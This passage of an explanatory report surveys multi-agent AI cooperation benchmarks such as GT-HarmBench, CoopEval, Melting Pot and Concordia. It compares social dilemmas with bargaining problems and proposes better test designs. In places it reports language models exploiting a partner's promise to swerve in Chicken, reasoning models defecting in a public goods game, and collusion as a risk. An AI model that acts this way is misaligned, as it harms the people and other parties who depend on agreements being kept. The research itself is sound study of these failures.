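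Each pairing played only three times, so the small differences between reputation, repetition and mediation may not mean much. The gap between contracts and the rest is larger. After simulated selection, the average payoff reached 5 with every mechanism included in the simulation, and also with no mechanism. Selection works in this game because the best equilibrium is the same for everyone.

The researchers left out three other mechanisms: messages before play, letting one player commit first, and correlated recommendations like a traffic light. Defecting in a dilemma remains the best choice under all three. Omitting them makes sense in a study of dilemmas, but they are the mechanisms that help most in Battle of the Sexes, as the earlier experiments with one-way messages suggest.

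### From AI risks to games

Cobben and colleagues cover more of the games. They used GPT-5.1 to classify the 1,612 valid entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks that other researchers have described. The model classified 604 entries as real strategic interactions between several actors and chose which of six simple games could describe each one. It then wrote a scenario for every match and scored the scenarios for realism and fit with the intended game. Of 1,816 scenarios, 1,535 passed.

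In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. The minister's country does best if only the rival accepts limits, but both countries do better with limits than with an arms race, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Most risks fit more than one game, and the average was three, partly because GPT-5.1 had instructions to be generous when matching them. It classified 83% of the 604 risks as possible Prisoner's Dilemmas, 80% as possible Stag Hunts, 64% as possible games of Chicken and 25% as possible Battles of the Sexes. A short description of a risk therefore often isn't enough to show which game it is, or whether the actors need penalties, assurance or a way to choose between equilibria. In the weapons example, a minister who preferred mutual limits even to a military advantage would be in a Stag Hunt.

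Relying on one model is a weakness, since GPT-5.1 chose the games, wrote the scenarios and judged them. As a check, two members of the research team classified 30 scenarios by hand and agreed with each other on 26. A separate program confirmed that nearly all the payoffs had the right order for their game.

Each of the 15 models read the two sides of a scenario separately and recommended an action to each side. A pair of recommendations counted as a success if it produced the highest total payoff. The benchmark adds two games to those in this report. In "Coordination", the players want to choose the same action and don't care which one, and in "No Conflict", the same action is best for everyone.

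| Game | Scenarios | Success with a copy | Change with a different model | Change with only the payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 47% | −13 points | −47 points |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 47% | +6 | −23 |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 57% | −7 | −11 |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | −1 | +2 |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | −8 | +18 |
| No Conflict | 28 | 100% | 0 | −7 |

The models' average success rate is the same in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, but different models did poorly in each. Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 84% of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios and 44% of the Battle of the Sexes scenarios, while DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in 8% and 50%. Across all 15 models, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.15, so how often a model cooperates in a dilemma poorly predicts how well two copies of it will coordinate.

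Much of the cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on the story. When Cobben and colleagues replaced the story with a table of payoffs, the models hardly cooperated. This agrees with the results of Tewolde and colleagues, who also described their games only through payoffs and found near-universal defection.

### Why a different partner helps in Battle of the Sexes

In most of the games, models did worse with a different model than with a copy of themselves, but in Battle of the Sexes they did better. If a model always chooses its own preferred option, it and its copy will never choose the same one. A match is more likely when its partner tends to accept the other player's preferred option. GPT-5.2 matched with its copy 40% of the time and with other models about 62% of the time.

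The learning agents that Stastny and colleagues tested, by contrast, coordinated better with their training partners because they had developed a shared convention during training. The language models had no such convention, and because they were identical, it was harder for one to insist while the other gave way.

The versions with only payoffs support this explanation. In Battle of the Sexes, the success rate fell to about 23%, less than half of what two players would achieve by choosing at random. Each copy most likely chose the concert with the higher payoff for itself. Something in the story must have occasionally led one side to give way.

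In Coordination, removing the story had the opposite effect, raising success to about 97%. The models seem to have used the order of the options as a focal point, since they mostly chose the first one listed. When the researchers kept the story, showed the payoffs and shuffled the options, success fell by an average of 10.5 points from about 85%. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost only 3 to 6 points, so they relied less on the order. This focal point works only if both players see the options in the same order, and two companies writing their own prompts would have no particular reason to ensure that.

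### How a promise to swerve causes a crash

To test the mechanisms, Cobben and colleagues added a paragraph to each scenario and gave the result to six models. They tested five mechanisms, each worded in four styles. In these tests, crashes in Chicken rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages.

The message described the action the other side intended to take, and the contract described that action as legally binding. In Chicken, that action was usually to swerve, and the best reply to a driver who will swerve is to go straight.

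Before they read this, most models swerved. The researchers analysed the reasoning of four models and found that the wish to prevent a catastrophe came up more often in Chicken than in any other game. A promise from the other driver removes this reason for caution. In a Stag Hunt, the same promise would strengthen a player's reason to cooperate, because hunting stag is the best choice when the other player does so too.

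A crash happens only if both sides react this way. If the two copies chose independently, a crash rate of 38% would mean that each went straight about 62% of the time. Their choices probably weren't independent, because some scenarios make both copies more likely to go straight, but at least 38% of the drivers must have done so.

But the 38% is not a realistic estimate of what contracts would do, because each side was told that the other was bound to swerve, while both remained free to go straight. A court that enforced both contracts would have prevented every crash. If only one driver had signed, the other could have gone straight safely, for payoffs of 5 and 1. Messages are a more natural case, since two drivers can both promise to swerve and both break the promise. The test does show that the models understood what the other side's commitment allowed them to do, and that many took advantage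 of it.

Across all the games, messages also raised the share of outcomes that were Nash equilibria by 8 percentage points, and contracts raised it by 10. A player who knows what the other will do can choose the best reply. Whether this helps both players depends on the game and on whether the other player is adjusting at the same time.

### A mediator that has already chosen

In these tests, the mediator raised the average success rate the most, by 31 points, and the contract raised it the least, by 3. Tewolde and colleagues, however, found that contracts outperformed mediation. The two groups use these terms for different mechanisms, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

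| Mechanism | Tewolde and colleagues | Cobben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | both players accept payments that depend on what each does | the other player is already bound to an action |
| Mediator | acts for players who delegate, under a rule they voted for | recommends an action to each player |

The first kind of contract changes what a player gains by defecting, while the second leaves the payoffs of the player reading it unchanged and so only makes defection safer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cobben and colleagues also test penalties and side payments as separate mechanisms, which are closer to what Tewolde and colleagues call contracts.

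The success of the recommending mediator is harder to interpret because the researchers selected the outcome before the models saw the prompts. They chose the outcome with the largest product of the two players' gains, measured from each player's lowest payoff, and inserted the matching actions into the prompts. Each prompt told the model that an impartial expert recommended its action.

In Battle of the Sexes, this can't identify a single outcome if the payoffs are exact mirror images, because both matches then have the same product. Someone, or the experiment's code, still had to pick one match so that the prompts could name an action. When both players receive matching advice, following it is an equilibrium, so the experiment is a reasonable test of whether models follow a recommendation. It doesn't show how two parties would choose a mediator or agree on what it should recommend.

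In Chicken, the mediator usually advised both drivers to swerve. A driver who knew this would do better by going straight, so the advice isn't a correlated equilibrium, unlike the traffic light described earlier. The prompt avoided this problem by omitting what the mediator had told the other driver. Models that follow such advice do so because they trust it or because it sounds responsible. An agent determined to win would have good reason to ignore it.

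A fairer test of selection would have two mediators recommend different matches in Battle of the Sexes, each favouring one player, so that the models have to decide which mediator to follow. Another test would let the models negotiate over the advice before receiving it, as Tewolde and colleagues let models propose and vote on mediators in dilemmas.

### Scoring when the players differ

Cobben and colleagues argue that using only symmetric scenarios isolates the strategic problem from differences in power or information, and that the simplest games have to be tested first. They expect their results to carry over to asymmetric versions of the same dilemmas. That seems reasonable for a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both sides are still tempted to defect even if one has more to gain. It is less convincing for bargaining, where disagreement about which outcome is fair often comes from asymmetry.

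Because of the symmetry, the researchers rarely had to choose between ideas of fairness. They scored success by the total payoff, and their other welfare functions would have favored different outcomes only in some of the Chicken scenarios. In Chicken, both drivers swerving gave the highest total in 61% of scenarios, the same total as one driver swerving in 33%, and a lower total in the remaining 6%.

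Those shares depend on the payoffs that GPT-5.1 wrote. When the researchers redrew the payoffs at random while keeping each player's order of preference, the best outcome in Chicken changed in 67% of draws. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the comparison between them is fairly reliable, but the 77% success rate in Chicken depends partly on the chosen payoffs.

The score for Battle of the Sexes has a different limitation. It counts either match as a full success, which is sensible if the only aim is to avoid a mismatch. But a model that always gave in to its partner would score as well as one that took turns or tossed a coin, even though its owner would get the less preferred match every time.

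With unequal players, the score would have to favour one of them. In the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes used earlier, the payoffs are 4 and 1 at Bach and 2 each at Stravinsky. The total is higher at Bach, so a model that advised both players to meet at Stravinsky would fail every time, even though it followed the egalitarian rule. The rule used to fill in the mediator's advice would not settle the choice either, because the product of the gains is 4 at both concerts. Whoever wrote the prompt would have to decide which player to favour.

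## Which games multi-agent AI safety research tests

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues complained that the environments researchers typically use to study cooperation between AI agents have a single cooperative outcome that all the agents can agree on. If this is still true, researchers are learning much more about how to stop agents from cheating than about how to help them choose between agreements. International relations scholars had a similar dispute in the 1980s over whether treaties were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

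The charge is vague, but parts of it are easy to check by counting how many test games are social dilemmas and how many have several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently. It also matters whether the tests include cross-play and whether the players' positions differ, since symmetry often suggests a fair outcome.

### Ten tests of cooperation

Three of the ten tests in the table below use reinforcement learning: the Coin Game, the set of four games that Stastny and colleagues used, and Melting Pot. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a suite of more than 50 small grid worlds and over 250 test scenarios. Developers can train agents in a world for as long as they like, but in the test the agents meet others they have never seen.

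The other seven use language models. Akata and colleagues had models play 144 simple games repeatedly. Welfare Diplomacy (2023) is a version of the board game Diplomacy in which countries can invest in their people's welfare instead of in armies. In GovSim (2024), models share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) introduced MoralSim, which puts the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game in moral settings, such as one where players choose whether to pay to protect users.

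*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest in which 25 teams entered agents for five social situations: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers considering a strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality show contestants playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. The last two tests are CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, and GT-HarmBench, by Cobben and colleagues.

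Tewolde and colleagues or Cobben and colleagues cite most of the ten, so they are a sample of well-known tests, not a complete list. Researchers who study dilemmas may also be more likely to cite others who do, which would make the charge look stronger than it is. The table classifies repeated games by a single round, because even the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a bargaining problem when patient players repeat it. It counts Chicken as a bargaining problem, not a dilemma.

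| Test | Games | Social dilemmas | Bargaining problems | Do positions differ? | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 1 | 1 | none | no | training partners; separately trained agents in some later studies |
| Stastny and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 2 (one is also a dilemma) | in 2 | separately trained agents |
| Melting Pot 2.0 | over 50 | many | several | in some | unfamiliar agents |
| Akata and colleagues | 144 | few | some | in most | other models, simple strategies |
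| Welfare Diplomacy | 1 | partly | yes, over territory | yes | copies, exploiters |
| GovSim | 3 | 3 | no clear one | no | copies |
| MoralSim | 2 | 2 | none | no | several types of opponent |
| Concordia contest | 5 | all five resemble dilemmas, according to the designers | haggling, pubs, Chicken | in some | unfamiliar agents, rival entries |
| CoopEval | 4, plus Stag Hunt as a baseline | 4 | none | in 1 | every pairing of six models |
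| GT-HarmBench | 6, in 1,535 scenarios | 490 scenarios | 520 scenarios | no | copies; other models in a secondary test |

Four of the ten studies test only dilemmas, apart from CoopEval's baseline, and six include at least one clear bargaining problem. Tests with unequal positions or unfamiliar partners are not rare either. But only Stastny and colleagues deliberately paired agents whose designers had given them different standards of fairness.

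The counts depend on what qualifies as a dilemma. In GT-HarmBench, the Prisoner's Dilemma accounts for 32% of the scenarios. Cobben and colleagues also call Chicken a social dilemma, because its equilibria differ from the outcome they consider best for the group, and this raises the share of dilemmas to 57%. A commons is also hard to classify. Fishers face a dilemma in limiting their total catch, but they must also decide how to divide it. If the fishers are identical, dividing the catch is hardly a problem because equal shares are the obvious choice.

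### Where the charge is right

Individual studies rely on dilemmas more than the large suites do. All four of the recent learning methods compared earlier were tested on the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only one was tested on Chicken and Stag Hunt. Studies of larger groups usually use public goods games. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) uses one to study how language models behave towards copies of themselves. It also describes two related studies, MoralSim and an experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues. In the Piedrahita experiment, seven models played a public goods game for 15 rounds, and the reasoning models often defected.

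Cobben and colleagues also think that earlier benchmarks cover too few kinds of game, writing that previous work tends to focus on conflict and misses whole categories of risk, such as miscoordination. They were introducing a new benchmark, so they had a reason to emphasise gaps in the old ones, as did Stastny and colleagues. Still, both groups' descriptions fit most of the smaller tests in the sample.

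The shortage of multi-agent tests may be a bigger problem than the choice of games. In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues found that only two of the hundreds of benchmarks on three popular leaderboards concerned multi-agent systems. A company that relies on those leaderboards will learn little about how its model handles dilemmas, let alone bargaining.

Dilemmas also influence which remedies researchers study. Tewolde and colleagues treat the ability to improve on a game's Nash equilibria as the "gold standard" for a cooperation mechanism, so they left some mechanisms out of CoopEval. If researchers used that standard to choose mechanisms in general, they would discard a coin toss, which solves Battle of the Sexes with almost no effort.

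Even a test that contains a bargaining problem may be scored like a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Concordia designers classified strategies in advance as cooperative or non-cooperative, and their protocol scores an agent by how many players end up cooperating. Smith and colleagues explain that this avoids having to compare one player's welfare with another's. This scoring works well for a strike, where joining is clearly the cooperative choice. But when merchants haggle, a deal at a high price and a deal at a low price are both cooperative, and the merchants disagree only about which to make.

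### Where the charge is wrong

Melting Pot is the best evidence against the charge that multi-agent research relies too heavily on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Fifteen of its worlds are based on simple payoff tables. Players gather tokens that stand for actions, then meet and receive payoffs that depend on what they gathered. Only two of the 15 worlds are Prisoner's Dilemmas. Stag Hunt, Chicken and Battle of the Sexes have two each, four are coordination games without conflict, and three are versions of rock-paper-scissors.

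*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) also trained agents on five Melting Pot worlds and tested them on a sixth. Four of the six were not dilemmas (Stag Hunt, Chicken and two coordination games). The other two were the Prisoner's Dilemma and Clean Up, a public goods problem. Battle of the Sexes was not included.

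Many of Melting Pot's tests, however, start after the other players have settled on an equilibrium. Its Battle of the Sexes has the same payoffs as the one used here, and half of the players are Bach fans. In one scenario, a Bach fan joins seven players who all choose Stravinsky, and does best by choosing it too. In another, seven of the agents being tested meet one unfamiliar player that won't change its choice, and they should keep to their own convention.

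The Stag Hunt scenarios in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced the suite, test whether a newcomer can recognise and follow a local convention, hunting stag among stag hunters and hare among hare hunters. In Melting Pot 2.0's fruit market, a newcomer should likewise trade at the price the established farmers already use. This skill is valuable, and simple self-play would not test it. But an agent could be excellent at following conventions and still have no way to reach agreement with an equally good agent that follows a different one.

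Melting Pot's territory worlds are closer to real bargaining. Players earn rewards by painting walls in their own colour, and can destroy walls or eliminate each other. In one version, five players start outside a maze that changes every time, and they must quickly reach an unspoken agreement on borders. In another, the players start in separate rooms, which suggest an obvious division. Comparing the two could show how much an obvious division helps players agree.

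The main score is the average reward of the agents under test, so it doesn't show why they did badly. Two players may never have agreed on a border, or one may have invaded after they agreed, and these failures need different remedies.

Much research on coordination with strangers uses games outside Melting Pot. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents that train together can develop a private code for these hints, which a new partner won't understand. Researchers have also used the video game Overcooked, in which players cook together, to test whether agents can adapt to human partners. Melting Pot has seven similar kitchens. In all of these games, the players share one score, so they have a selection problem but nothing to bargain over.

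Automated negotiation is also much older than language models. Since 2010, an annual competition has pitted negotiating programs written by different teams against each other, usually with private preferences and a deadline. The competition is a partial counterexample to Stastny and colleagues' claim that the negotiation literature had not tested independently trained agents. The teams worked separately, but most of the early programs were hand-written, so they had not learned conflicting standards in training.

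### Do these strands reach safety research?

Tim Baarslag, who has long worked on automated negotiation, and Jesse Clifton both helped write the Concordia paper. Clifton also worked with Stastny and on the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, a broad survey of the dangers of many AI systems interacting. The report lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as the three main ways such systems can fail.

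Hammond and colleagues list miscoordination separately from conflict, but this does not quite distinguish selection problems from enforcement problems. They use "miscoordination" mainly for agents with the same, or nearly the same, goals, and "conflict" for any outcome that isn't Pareto-optimal when goals differ. Two drivers who can't decide which side of the road to use have therefore miscoordinated, while two concert-goers who miss each other in Battle of the Sexes are in conflict, as are two prisoners who defect.

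The report's own experiment on miscoordination involved agents with common interests. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Either rule would have suited both drivers, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers gave the models incompatible rules on purpose, so the result shows that such a mismatch can cause coordination to fail, but not how common such mismatches are.

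Hammond and colleagues recommend research on principles for choosing between equilibria, and they explain how private information can prevent a deal in bargaining. They also point out that most work on coordinating with unfamiliar agents uses fairly simple games where players have common interests, and that games where players have mixed motives may require new techniques.

This gap could become more important as AI improves. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to reduce failures between agents with the same goals. They don't expect general progress to fix bargaining failures, because a more capable agent can still have good reason to hide what it would accept or to demand more. If they are right, Hanabi and Overcooked cover the part of the selection problem most likely to shrink without special effort.

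### Should dilemmas come first?

A researcher could accept all of this and still defend the emphasis on dilemmas. Free-riding may do more harm than failed bargaining, because a collapsed fishery or a polluted river can be impossible to restore, while negotiators can often try again. Enforcement may also have to come before bargaining, since in Fearon's model states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they couldn't enforce.

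The argument about sequence is good, but it also implies that bargaining will need more attention once researchers find reliable ways to enforce agreements between AI systems.

The claim about harm is much less certain, and it would be misleading to attribute all the damage to free-riding. Hammond and colleagues name two widely recognised causes of costly conflict: uncertainty about the other side, and the inability to make a credible promise of peace. Uncertainty can make bargaining fail even when both sides would keep a deal, while the inability to make a credible promise is an enforcement problem. Climate policy has a similar mix of bargaining and enforcement problems. Countries are tempted to let others cut emissions, but they also disagree about how to divide the effort fairly, as Stastny and colleagues note.

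Existing data offer only weak guidance. For GT-HarmBench, GPT-5.1 found far more possible Prisoner's Dilemmas than Battles of the Sexes, but it accepted loose matches. Each scenario has a severity score from 1 to 10, so researchers could check whether Prisoner's Dilemmas score higher. But the same model wrote both the scenarios and the scores, so this comparison would mostly show how that model rates severity.

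The Concordia results are more direct evidence of difficulty, though not of harm. Before the contest, the designers labelled each situation with the abilities they thought it required. The agents averaged 43% of the possible score. They did worse where they needed to discourage antisocial behaviour, which is closer to enforcement, and where they needed to negotiate, coordinate or follow conventions. The expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower for each of these labels, so neither kind of problem was clearly harder. All the agents used Gemma 2, a small model from 2024, and some did badly because the model lost track of the task.

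Case histories would be better evidence about harm. Researchers could collect failed negotiations and broken agreements, estimate the harm from each, and ask whether a trusted enforcer would have prevented it. They would also need to include talks that never started because nobody expected a deal to be kept, though these leave few records. As AI agents begin to trade and negotiate for companies, their logs could make this research much easier.

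### Why adding Chicken may not be enough

Fearon thought no two-by-two game represents bargaining well. In Battle of the Sexes, each player acts once and knows the other's payoffs, and there are only two possible agreements. Real negotiators can propose a compromise, trade one issue for another, conceal what they would accept and wait for the other side to give in. Adding Chicken to a benchmark that uses the Prisoner's Dilemma introduces the problem of selecting between equilibria, but none of these features.

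A bargaining test that allows only two possible agreements may exaggerate how often bargaining fails, because players can't split the difference. It may also understate delay if no player has private information, which is one of the main reasons bargaining takes time.

Benchmarks also use only a few of the two-by-two games. A standard classification cited by Cobben and colleagues lists 144 different games in which players never rank two outcomes equally, and only 12 of them are symmetric. GT-HarmBench uses six symmetric games. Cobben and colleagues defend leaving out the asymmetric ones with the example of a regulator and a firm, which both face the question of whether to cooperate even though the regulator is more powerful. But if the two are negotiating the size of a fine, their relative power is a large part of the dispute.

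An important advantage of small games is that failures are easy to diagnose. If two players choose different concerts, they have clearly failed to coordinate, while a poor result in a long negotiation could come from stubbornness, dishonesty or confusion. A good benchmark would probably use small games to isolate each problem and longer games to test whether the results carry over.

### What a better test would include

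Suppose two companies share a computer for 10 hours, and each sends an AI agent to negotiate the division. An hour is worth 2 to the first company and 1 to the second, and neither gets anything without a deal. The usual rules then recommend different divisions:

| Rule | Hours for the first company | Hours for the second company | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 10 | 0 | 20, 0 |
| Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5 | 5 | 10, 5 |
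| Egalitarian | 3.33 | 6.67 | 6.67, 6.67 |

If the first developer's agent follows the Nash solution and the second's follows the egalitarian rule, the agents will ask for a total of 11.67 hours, even though each asks only for what its own rule gives it. If a test used only the utilitarian score, the first agent would look too generous and the second badly selfish. Test designers should therefore report each side's payoff and whether the outcome was Pareto-optimal.

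Private information can also prevent a deal. Suppose the second company may have a spare machine that is worth 6 to it if the talks fail. If it has the machine, it will refuse any offer below 6 hours. The first company doesn't know whether the machine exists and is deciding whether to offer 5 hours or 6. Offering 6 leaves it with 4 hours, worth 8. Offering 5 leaves it with 5 hours, worth 10, but only if there is no spare machine. If the chance of a spare machine is 10%, offering 5 has an expected value of 9, so the first company does better to risk having no deal. The agents may therefore fail to agree even if they are honest, capable and share the same idea of fairness.

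After reaching a deal, each company could secretly run jobs during the other's hours, which brings back the enforcement problem. A test should score whether agents keep a deal separately from whether they reach one. If one pair of agents makes a deal in all of 100 negotiations but cheats on 30, and another makes only 70 deals but keeps them all, both pairs have a cooperation rate of 70%. Penalties for cheating could help the first pair a lot but would do nothing for the second, which might need a mediator or a coin toss.

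The designers could also run the same negotiations with a perfect enforcer, with the division fixed in advance, with both, and with neither. Comparing the results would show how much value the agents lose to cheating and how much to failed bargaining, at least in that setting. These results would be more useful for deciding which problem to work on first than a count of the benchmarks that contain each game.

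Finally, different teams should build the agents separately and choose their own standards of fairness. The Concordia contest did part of this by having the best entries play each other. But every team had to use the same language model, and the organisers announced in advance how they would measure cooperation. Those choices made the contest fairer and cheaper to enter, but also gave the agents more in common than two companies' negotiators might have.
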